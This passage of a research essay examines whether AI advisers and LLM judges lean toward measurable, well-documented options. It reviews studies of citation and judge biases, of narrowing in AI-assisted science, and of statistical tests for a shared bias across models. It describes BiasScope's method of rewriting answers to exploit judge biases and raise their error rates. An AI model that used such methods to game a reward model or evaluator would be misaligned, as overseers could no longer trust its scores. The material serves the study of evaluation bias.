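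People preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation, but they also preferred answers with fewer citations, by 3.5 points. The four models favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork, the only one of the four that its developers trained as a reward model, favoured fewer citations by 12.8 points. Llama had a slight preference for fewer, and the other two showed no significant preference either way. These are correlations, so some unmeasured quality of the answers may explain part of them.

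The researchers also altered the reference lists of answers, but not the text, in a smaller set of 169 pairs. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four judges less likely to pick the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, reduced their preference by only 2 to 4 points, even though this would make a claim harder to check than a wrong year would. The judges could not open the links, so they were responding to how the documentation looked rather than to whether anyone could check it.

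### Biases that a model found in other models

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search for previously unlisted biases in models that judge answers. A strong teacher model rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for length. If the judge prefers the rewritten answer, it explains its choice, and the teacher checks the explanation for signs of another bias. The teacher then rewrites a new set of wrong answers to appeal to that suspected bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the method adds the bias to its list.

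The search started with seven biases and confirmed between 14 and 48 in each of seven small open models. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the models' error rate as judges by 6.9 points on average.

The paper describes two of the biases it discovered as representative. Novelty bias is a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Exact match bias is a tendency to prefer answers that reproduce a source's wording over equally correct answers that don't. Exact match bias resembles a preference for documentation, but novelty bias seems to have the opposite effect, since an established option is more likely to have a record that someone can check.

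Some of the confirmed biases may be noise. A candidate passed if the judge's error rate rose at all, and with about 600 test pairs, chance alone can move that rate by a percentage point or two. Length also explains more of the effect than the researchers suggest. On a second set of pairs, rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent, but the rate fell to 27.9 when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length. The cuts may also have removed some of the biased material, so the true effect probably lies between the last two figures.

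BiasScope would be more useful for testing whether AI advice favours legible options if independent people classified each bias on its list as favouring the legible side, the other side or neither. A long list with no clear majority would be hard to reconcile with a single lean. A majority for the legible side would suggest such a lean, although it could also come from one habit that the list counts many times in slightly different forms.

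*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, examines five features that models trained on preferences may overvalue: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague answer gives a distant reader little to check, so a reward model that favoured vague answers would be evidence against a general preference for legibility.

The citation experiment also included a separate set of 100 pairs in which the plain answer was slightly more specific and the answer with citations slightly more generic. GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 50.5 per cent of the time and the plain one about 17 per cent, with ties for the rest. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the difference in specificity small, and people mostly rated the pairs as ties. Even so, GPT-5.5 rewarded the appearance of documentation more than the detail that would have made the answer easier to check.

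### From a well-sourced answer to a measurable action

An answer can present its evidence well whatever it recommends. If two answers both advise the clinic manager to keep her receptionist, but only one names three studies of personal contact with patients, GPT-5.5 would probably prefer the one with the studies. That preference doesn't favour the text-message reminders, and it could even favour the receptionist if training taught a model to look for published work that supports keeping her.

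A reward for naming sources would favour the reminders only if their advantages were easier to source. Suppose a model recommends each option half the time, and names a source in 90 per cent of its answers recommending the reminders but only 30 per cent of those recommending the receptionist. Training then rewards only the naming of sources. With β = 1 and Claude's odds of about 3 to 1, answers that name a source become about three times as common relative to the rest. The reminders get a weight of 0.9 × 3.05 + 0.1 = 2.85 and the receptionist 0.3 × 3.05 + 0.7 = 1.62, so the trained model recommends the reminders 64 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.5's odds, the figure is 72 per cent. If sources were equally common for both options, it would stay at 50 per cent.

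The 90 and 30 per cent are invented, and the result depends on the difference between them. Someone could measure that difference by collecting a model's answers to many such dilemmas and counting how often each recommendation comes with a source. The calculation also assumes that the judges give a source as much weight in advice as they did in answers to factual questions. A judge that considers whether the advice suits the client might give it much less.

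None of the experiments in this section links a preference for answers that show evidence to recommendations for measurable courses of action. The closest are Chen and Koudas's experiments on product rankings. Chen and Koudas gave models products with identical facts but different brand names, and the rankings changed with the names. They attribute this to what the models already believed about the brands. The products did not differ in how measurable they were.

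A direct test would give a judge four answers to the manager's question. Two would recommend the reminders and two the receptionist, and within each pair only one answer would name its sources. People would first have to rate the two recommendations as equally good for the clinic described, because otherwise the judge might be right to prefer one. The difference within each pair would measure how much the judge rewards naming sources. The difference between the pairs, with sources matched, would measure whether it favours the measurable option itself. If the judge consistently gave the receptionist lower marks in that second comparison, training on its verdicts could directly teach a model to favour measurable options.

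## Observation of fields and organizations that have adopted AI

If AI advice pushes people toward measurable options, fields that have used AI for years may already show the effect. Science is a good place to look because published papers record what researchers chose to study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers and cluster in areas with plenty of data. This clustering resembles the suspected preference for measurable options, but the study is about AI as a research tool, and very little of it concerns advice.

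### How the study measured the range of topics

The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to identify papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts checked a sample of the results, with three labelling each paper, and they nearly always agreed. Measured against their labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of those it examined.

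A second model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar lists. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, averaged their lists to find a centre *c*, and calculated

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the list for paper *i*. This is the distance from the centre to the most distant paper. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, and did the same for papers without AI. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and there was a gap in all six disciplines.

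The figure is a distance, so it doesn't mean that scientists study 4.63 per cent fewer topics. It also compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. In a random batch of 1,000 papers from the whole collection, only seven or eight would use AI, so even a very narrow set of AI papers would hardly change the extent of the batch. Science as a whole contracts only if AI draws scientists away from unusual topics they would otherwise have studied.

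Shared vocabulary may explain part of the gap. The abstracts of AI papers tend to contain phrases like "neural network", which could place them closer together even if the diseases or rocks they study are just as varied. Researchers could check this by deleting such phrases before converting the abstracts, or by comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy.

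The 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists is based entirely on citations. Engagement is the number of citations among papers that cite the same original paper, as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is n(n − 1)/2 for *n* papers. Ten papers can cite one another at most 45 times, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20 per cent. A 22 per cent fall would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI work gathers around a few popular results without growing into connected new fields. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a range of subjects 3.46 per cent wider than those citing other papers. Papers on more varied subjects have less reason to cite one another, so lower engagement could partly reflect a wider audience.

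### Scientists who were already ahead

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These comparisons are misleading as estimates of AI's effect on a scientist, partly because the study classes anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have a 39 per cent chance of having at least one AI paper, and someone with five papers would have a 5 per cent chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be more likely to be classed as AI scientists even if AI did nothing for them.

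In a better comparison in the paper's supplement, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24 per cent more citations a year. In a similar comparison matched on early output, they published 10 per cent more papers. These gains are large enough to tempt people to use AI, but they are a small fraction of the headline ones. Matching also can't remove differences that the early records didn't yet show, such as ambition or a well-funded laboratory.

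The same problem affects the comparison of topic range. If the scientists who took up AI already worked in crowded areas, their papers would cover a narrower range of topics than average even if AI had not changed their choices. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

### Data-rich topics

Comparing topics provides evidence that AI work favours data-rich areas. The share of a topic's papers that used AI was almost unrelated to the topic's earlier citations, novelty or funding (correlations below 0.1). It was more closely related to the abundance of data, with a correlation of 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. Squaring these correlations, data abundance accounts for about 6, 13 and 18 per cent, respectively, of the variation in AI use between topics.

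However, the researchers measured data abundance by how often words like "data" and "dataset" appear in a topic's titles and abstracts. If that count includes the AI papers, some of the correlation is automatic, because people who train a model usually mention the dataset. Counting the words only in papers published before AI reached the topic would solve this. Data abundance also doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because when topics were sorted into ten tiers by data abundance, AI papers still covered less ground than other papers in every tier.

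Even a solid correlation would not establish the mechanism. Nobody can train an image classifier without images, so people who use one will work where there are images. That is a limit on what the tool can do, whereas a legibility lean would be a preference in an adviser that could discuss either option. Support vector machines, which sort cases into categories, and principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few, are among the most common methods in the AI papers, and neither gives advice about what to study.

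If the need for data causes the shift, it should appear only in work that uses AI. If advice causes it, it should also appear in the other work of people who consult a chatbot, including fieldwork and experiments done without AI. Hao and colleagues' data can't test this, because a biologist who asked a chatbot what to study next and then did the experiments by hand would count as a non-user. Only about 12 per cent of the papers in their data date from 2023 or later. The narrowing appears in those papers too, but they mix language models with every other kind of machine learning.

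### How accurate data can narrow a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how a whole field can shift toward documented options even if nobody overrates them. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. In the paper's model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds, and everyone sees the value of any project that someone has tried.

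One example in the paper has five people and five projects. Each project is worth 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. With no data, each person tries a different project. They have a 67 per cent chance of finding a project worth 15, and each person can expect about 14.6 in total over the two rounds.

Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who takes it twice gets 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore picks the known project and gets 12, and nobody finds a project worth 15. That 12 is less than they would have expected with no data at all. A person who explored would lose 2.4 in the first round and gain 1.8 in the second. The other four would also gain 1.8 each, but the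 explorer would receive none of that.

In an online experiment, 180 people looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Revealing a medium-value gem cut the share of mountains that groups explored by 39 percentage points and reduced their earnings by about 5 per cent. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect. The streetlight effect weakened when players had to compete for the same gem, and it disappeared when only one player could profit from each gem.

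Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked at research into the genes behind human diseases. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers followed that lead, and the gene responsible, ABCA1, was not found until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, the early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene in 1991. Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than those with only poor ones. Scientists tend to study a gene earlier if mice have it too, so some early leads are partly a matter of luck. The researchers used this to check that the result wasn't just a difference between easy and hard diseases, and it held.

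None of these studies involved an AI adviser, and no one in the model has a bias toward numbers. But an unbiased adviser that served each client separately would produce the same result. If text reminders have a decent record, an AI adviser could correctly recommend them to every clinic manager who asked, and no clinic would find out whether a good receptionist works better. An observer would see the whole health system shift toward the measurable option even though no single recommendation was wrong.

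Competition can also narrow a search. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that can combine similar ideas, which is safe, or distant ones, which fails more often but earns more when it succeeds. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace each new product sooner, which shrinks the reward for a risky success. Under some conditions, firms become more adventurous as they automate a little of their research and more cautious as they automate a lot. Competition discourages exploration in this model because rivals cut short the reward for a breakthrough, whereas it encourages exploration in the gem experiment because rivals take away the reward for copying.

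### Artificial intelligence in neglected areas

AI can also provide data where there was none. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins from its AlphaFold2 system. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no known structure later rose by 15 to 40 per cent, relative to proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026), a separate study of 245,396 experimental structures, reports that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after the release. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2 and in proteins for which its predictions were confident.

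These results contradict the idea that AI always draws research toward well-documented subjects. They fit the idea that researchers study subjects they have information about, since the neglected proteins attracted attention once they had structures. Unbiased scientists would do the same, because a predicted structure makes a protein easier to study.

AI papers can be more novel individually while covering a narrower range of topics as a group. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that AI papers cover a less diverse set of topics than other papers and rely more on linear models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI papers score higher on novelty, though the size of the advantage depends on how they use AI. For example, if a hundred teams each apply image recognition to a different kind of scan, every paper combines ideas in a new way, but all of them are about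 image recognition.

Two studies come closer to advice because they involve language models that suggest ideas or reading. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the literature that the agents started from. This controlled test of what models propose shows narrowing rather than a preference for measurable subjects, since a hundred proposals to interview patients would also be narrow.

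In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared people who reached papers on a large preprint site through Bing with those who came through Google when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26 per cent higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Scientists whose abstracts showed signs of language-model writing also began to cite more books and newer work, and the works they cited were no more influential than before.

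This is weak evidence against the idea that AI advice favours measurable options. Citation counts are the easiest measure of a paper's merit for an outsider to check, so an adviser that favoured such measures would presumably send readers to highly cited papers. The researchers don't claim to have shown causation. The chatbot may also have attracted different users to Bing, and the data end in June 2024, so they cover only early models.

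### What would tie a shift to advice

Existing data could extend the Bing comparison. Kusumegi and colleagues linked papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities to the works they cite. Coders who don't know which authors use language models could sort those works into quantitative studies and others, such as ethnographies and legal arguments. If adopters began to cite more quantitative work than similar non-adopters writing on the same subjects, that would suggest that the models' recommendations, or the ways adopters use them, favour measurement.

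A staggered rollout is the ideal way to study organizations. Suppose a health authority gives an AI adviser to 20 clinics in January and to another 20 a year later, in an order decided by lot. Before the rollout, people who haven't seen the adviser's answers rate each kind of spending by how easily a distant office could check its benefits. Text reminders would rate high and a receptionist low. If the share of flexible spending on high-rated items rises from 50 to 56 per cent in the first group and from 50 to 53 per cent in the group still waiting, the effect of the adviser is (56 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 3 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new reporting rule.

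Forty clinics would be too few to detect this. If the change in spending varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 10 points, two groups of 20 can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points. Detecting 3 points would take about 175 clinics in each group.

Even a clear shift toward reminder systems would not prove that the adviser favours them, because it may only have told managers about systems they hadn't heard of. Another group of clinics should therefore get a search tool with the same evidence but no recommendations. Any extra shift in the clinics with the adviser would then come from its recommendations. To judge whether those recommendations were mistaken, a panel would need to review a sample of the managers' questions, given the same facts but not the adviser's answers. Cases where the panel prefers the receptionist but the adviser recommends reminders would suggest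 a lean toward reminders.

The researchers must also measure something that the clinics don't. They could ask a sample of patients every few months whether they would ring the clinic if they were worried, and keep the results from the managers and the adviser so that nobody starts targeting them. Without this, the study could miss the most important harm, the loss of benefits that the clinics' own measures don't capture.

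In a randomized trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small-business owners access to an AI adviser (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, and those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse. The trial measured revenue and profit, so it can't show whether the advice harmed anything less visible, such as staff loyalty. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and the difference came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Researchers who looked only at spending could therefore mistake managers' own preferences for a bias in the AI's advice, so they need to keep the conversations as well.

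AI developers have large numbers of conversations in which people ask for advice. To show whether that advice favours measurable options, a usage report would have to record the options each person described, which one the model favoured, and which came with figures. Counts of topics such as business or health would not help much. Developers also change their models on known dates. If controlled tests showed that a new version leaned further toward measurable options, organizations that used it should shift toward those options soon after the change, while those that used another company's model should not.

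## Statistical tests for one factor behind many quirks

If organizations did follow a new model toward measurable options, that would show a tendency in one kind of choice. The stronger version of the legibility claim is that a single tendency underlies a model's biases in many kinds of choice. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether worry, irritability and low mood express one trait, and researchers have begun to apply psychologists' methods to language models.

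### A formula for the scores

Suppose a researcher measures 20 quirks in each of several dozen models. A score is positive if the model favours the legible option more than an unbiased adviser would, and negative if it favours that option less. If zero meant an even split, an unbiased adviser would score above zero on many quirks.

The simplest formula for the scores is

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ + λⱼLᵢ + kⱼbᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

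where yᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on quirk *j*, and aⱼ is the average score on that quirk across all models. Lᵢ is the model's legibility lean, expressed as its distance from the average model in standard deviations. The loading, λⱼ, is the amount by which the score rises when the lean rises by one standard deviation.

The third term is response style, a habit of answering based on a question's form rather than its content, such as picking option B or agreeing with any statement. The strength of the habit is bᵢ, and kⱼ is +1 if the habit favours the legible pole on that quirk and −1 if it favours the other. The noise, eᵢⱼ, includes any cause that affects only one quirk.

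Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations between quirks. If response style plays no part and the researcher rescales every quirk to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two quirks is the product of their loadings. Suppose quirks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.48, quirks 1 and 3 at 0.40, and quirks 2 and 3 at 0.30. Then

λ₁² = (0.48 × 0.40)/0.30 = 0.64,

so the first loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the others. Three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings, which leaves nothing to check the formula against. Twenty quirks have 190 correlations and only 20 loadings. Software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing all 190, and a poor match means that one factor is not enough.

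The analysis doesn't show what the factor is. Positive scores always mean a lean toward the legible option, so a general preference for legibility should produce loadings of the same sign on nearly every quirk. If written policy has a positive loading and central purchasing a negative one, models that favour written policy more than most also favour local purchasing more than most, and the factor must be something other than a preference for legibility.

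### A lean that every model shares

Correlations across models reflect only how the models differ from one another. Suppose four models score 8, 8, 12 and 12 on written policy, and 8, 12, 8 and 12 on pay by results. All four lean clearly toward the legible pole on both quirks, but the correlation between the quirks is zero. Suppose four other models score −10, −5, 5 and 10 on both quirks. The correlation is 1, although the models don't lean either way on average.

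In the formula, Lᵢ is a distance from the average model, so a lean that all models share equally goes into the averages, aⱼ. A factor analysis would miss it. Testing the claim therefore requires both counting how many averages fall on the legible side and analysing the correlations.

The tests can give different results. If most averages favour the legible pole but the quirks don't correlate, every model may lean the same way, or the quirks may have separate causes that happen to act in the same direction. If the quirks correlate but the averages are balanced, some models lean toward legible options and others lean away, so the effect on society depends on which models people use.

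Models seem to have a lot in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The errors correlated at 0.39 on average, and Kohli estimates that nine such judges carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average across 568 questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

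*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used a formula much like the one above to separate what models share from how they differ. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. Agreement between the models about particular words accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between models on particular words for 16.9 per cent. These differences weren't random, because a model's unusual ratings on one quality helped to predict its unusual ratings on others. But the shared part was about twice as large, and correlations across models would miss it. Some of that agreement is presumably just accuracy, since most people would also rate "sunshine" as pleasant.

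### Counting signs

For the first test, the researcher averages each quirk over the models and notes whether the result is positive. If the quirks had no common direction, each sign would be like a coin toss. With 20 quirks, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.04, and for 14 to 6 it would be 0.12. In the seven business choices that Romasanta and colleagues studied, all three clear results went against the legible pole, but three results would all point the same way by chance one time in four.

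If three-quarters of all quirks really favoured the legible pole, a sample of 20 would reach the threshold of 15 only about 62 per cent of the time. With 30 quirks and a threshold of 21, the chance of detecting the tilt rises to 80 per cent. Testing more models does not help in the same way, because 50 models tested on 20 quirks still give only 20 signs.

The probability of 0.04 is valid only if the researcher chose the quirks without regard to the claim. Suppose there are 40 quirks, 20 favouring each pole, and critics of measurement notice 15 of those that favour the legible pole but only 5 of the others. Three-quarters of the quirks on their list would favour the legible pole, although the models have no overall lean. To avoid this, the researcher could fix the list before running any model, perhaps by drawing choices at random from a large set of real requests for advice.

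People who haven't seen the results must also decide which pole is the legible one. Suppose the legible pole is obvious for 14 quirks, and nine of them favour it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.42. If someone who knows the results then classifies six ambiguous quirks, all in the claim's favour, the count becomes 15 of 20.

Blind coding keeps the researcher from choosing labels that fit the results. At least two coders would read a description of both options, in random order and without the models' answers, and say which one a distant party could check more easily, or answer "neither". They should rate measurement, documentation and standardization separately. Before looking at the scores, the researcher would drop any quirk that the coders label "neither" or can't agree on.

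The signs must also be independent. If the 20 quirks are really ten habits, each measured twice, the evidence is closer to eight signs out of ten, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.11. Coders could group quirks that seem to be versions of the same habit and count each group once.

### Correlating the quirks

Two quirks that each have a loading of 0.6 correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To detect a correlation *r* with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs roughly

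n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/artanh *r*)²

independent models. For *r* = 0.36, artanh *r* is 0.377 and *n* is about 59. A full factor analysis uses all 190 correlations together, so it may manage with fewer, but many studies of bias in language models fall far short of either number. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models. That is plenty of data about each model, but with eight models a correlation must exceed 0.7 to be significant.

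The 59 models may not be independent, because developers release the same design in several sizes and build new models from old ones. With 54 models from 23 families, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36 would be 77 per cent if all the models were independent. It would fall to 39 per cent if models from the same family were exact copies, because the sample would then be equivalent to 23 models.

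The true figure is somewhere in between. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Whatever all models share does not affect the correlations between quirks, so the 0.34 may not matter here. But the extra similarity within families makes one developer's habits look like a pattern that holds across models.

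Family names are an imperfect guide to which models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Having the same developer raised that rate by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 5 or 6 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a small experiment that judges from two families made more similar errors than two sizes of the same model did.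 Researchers could therefore group models by how similar their answers are on unrelated questions, as well as by name.

### When response style looks like a trait

A response style can create a common factor even when models have no lean towards legible options. Suppose the legible option is always option B, and models differ in how strongly they tend to pick B regardless of its content. If this habit accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in each quirk, every pair of quirks correlates at 0.36. A legibility lean with a loading of 0.6 on every quirk would produce the same correlations.

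Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found something similar in tests of personality and attitudes to risk. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Some items are forward-keyed, so agreeing counts toward the trait, as with "I worry about things" for neuroticism. Others are reverse-keyed, so agreeing counts against the trait, as with "I keep my cool". A trait moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing moves them the same way.

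On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who worries a lot might average 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference, 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4, and the style estimate is the average minus the midpoint, (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0. A model that averages 4 on both kinds has a neutral trait estimate of 3 and a style estimate of 1. On the forward-keyed items alone, the model and the person would look equally neurotic.

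For neuroticism, the two averages had a correlation of −0.82 among people, so people who agreed with one kind of item tended to reject the other. Among models, the correlation was +0.68. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from style is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five personality traits in the questionnaire, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

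The study also shows how easily a false factor can arise. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. The correlation was close to zero on tests with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between lotteries, where the equivalent precaution is to make the risky option A in some problems and B in others.

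These percentages describe differences between models, so a trait that all models shared equally would not affect them. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may mean little to a language model, in which case a trait could not influence how it responds to their content. Requests for advice give a model more meaningful content to respond to. The ten proprietary models showed less response bias than the open ones, though ten are too few for firm conclusions.

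Asking each question both ways removes response style from the test of the legibility claim. The written policy is option A in half the runs and option B in the other half. Some prompts ask whether the clinic should write the rule down, and others ask whether it should leave the matter to the manager's discretion. The style term enters once as +b and once as −b, so it cancels in the average. Asking both ways also protects the count of signs, which would be misleading if models preferred the first option and the legible one always came first.

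### Two studies with dozens of models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful precedent for a correlation test. The researchers gave 54 open-weight models from 23 families text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating digits, naming colours despite misleading words and betting on their own answers. They then compared the real scores with randomly shuffled ones and kept only the factors that were stronger than chance would produce, which left two. The first accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The second was unstable when they repeatedly resampled whole families, which shows why they treated the family as the unit.

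Their test of groupings would work well for the legibility claim. They had sorted the tasks into five groups in advance, such as working memory and social reasoning, and checked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped to predict its score on the remaining one. They made each prediction for a family they had left out when fitting the method. The groups reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. Of all 600,600 possible groupings of the same sizes, 14.6 per cent did at least as well.

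A researcher could do the same with a mix of unrelated quirks and quirks that blind coders had linked to legibility. If legibility is a real factor, the coders' grouping should predict a new family's quirks better than nearly all random groupings. In simulations with groupings as strong as those found in people, this comparison identified the right grouping in 97 of 100 cases.

CogBattery can't test the legibility claim itself, because its tasks mostly measure how well a model performs rather than what it recommends. It also doesn't cover closed models, including the ones many people ask for advice.

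Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested something closer to decisions. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases and collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The least biased model, o4-mini, gave biased answers 17.8 per cent of the time, and the most biased, the smallest version of Qwen2.5, 57.3 per cent. The paper does not analyse how the biases vary together, but the correlations can be calculated from its table of scores. Across the 45 models, resistance to framing (judging a surgeon differently depending on whether the statistic gives deaths or survivals) correlates at about 0.88 with resistance to what the paper calls prospect theory bias (overweighting possible losses). Resistance to framing correlates at only about 0.31 with resistance to overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances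 could explain).

The 0.88 probably reflects general ability more than a shared bias. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, resistance to framing rises from 0.30 to 0.56 and resistance to prospect theory bias from 0.41 to 0.63. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Correlating quirks across models of very different ability may detect that same factor and mistake it for a shared bias. When Hou, Jiang and colleagues removed the effect of size from each task and repeated their analysis, the first dimension's share of the variation fell from 39 to 27 per cent. A test for a legibility factor would need the same step.

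Neither study can be used to count how many biases lean towards the more measurable, documentable or standardized option, because the tasks and most of the biases don't involve such an option. Eight biases would be too few anyway. If each were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance with a probability of 0.07 (two-sided).

### Rival single factors

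Even if the quirks share a factor, it might not be legibility. Several other tendencies would often favour the same options as a preference for legibility, so researchers can tell them apart only in choices where they favour different options.

| Rival factor | Why it could pass for a legibility lean | A choice that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| What sounds good | "Evidence-based" and "transparent" are words of praise | A plainly described checklist, or a vague but appealing "culture of trust" |
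| Caution | Documented options are often the safe ones | A bold reform with good trial results, or leaving things as they are |
| Familiarity | People write more about programmes that have figures | A little-known scheme with good figures, or a famous one without any |
| Answer order | The legible option may always come first | The same two options in both orders |

A preference for options that sound good is the factor with the most support from evidence on advice itself, because it fits the clear results of the business-choice study. Reverse-keying doesn't control for this factor. Meyer and colleagues point out that a preference for socially desirable answers depends on what an item says, so it shows up as a trait. Researchers need separate blind ratings of how attractive each option sounds.

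Caution is consistent with the INSEAD study of impaired colleagues, in which the chance of physical harm influenced the models more than a duty to report did. Researchers can measure caution separately with choices like those Knipper and colleagues used, such as one between a guaranteed 100 coins and a gamble that pays 150 on average but could lose 50. If the models that take the guaranteed coins are also the ones that recommend written policy, caution may explain both.

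Familiarity is harder to separate from legibility because signs of popularity often contain numbers. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding a note such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a product made models 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points less accurate at choosing the best one. The note signals popularity and also contains a figure. To tell which affects the choice, a researcher could compare it with "a bestseller", which signals popularity without a number, and with a precise but irrelevant figure such as the weight of the packaging.

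Answer order strongly affects models' choices in some settings. In CogBattery's betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, even when they were good at the underlying task. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time. Balancing the order removes this factor and takes little extra work, whereas removing the other three requires new scenarios.

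Comparing how many signs each factor predicts correctly will rarely show which factor explains the quirks better. Suppose legibility correctly predicts 15 of 20 signs and attractive wording predicts 17. If they disagree about six quirks, wording is right on four of those and legibility on two, and chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. Only the quirks on which the factors disagree help to choose between them, so the researcher should add many of these to the list before running any model.

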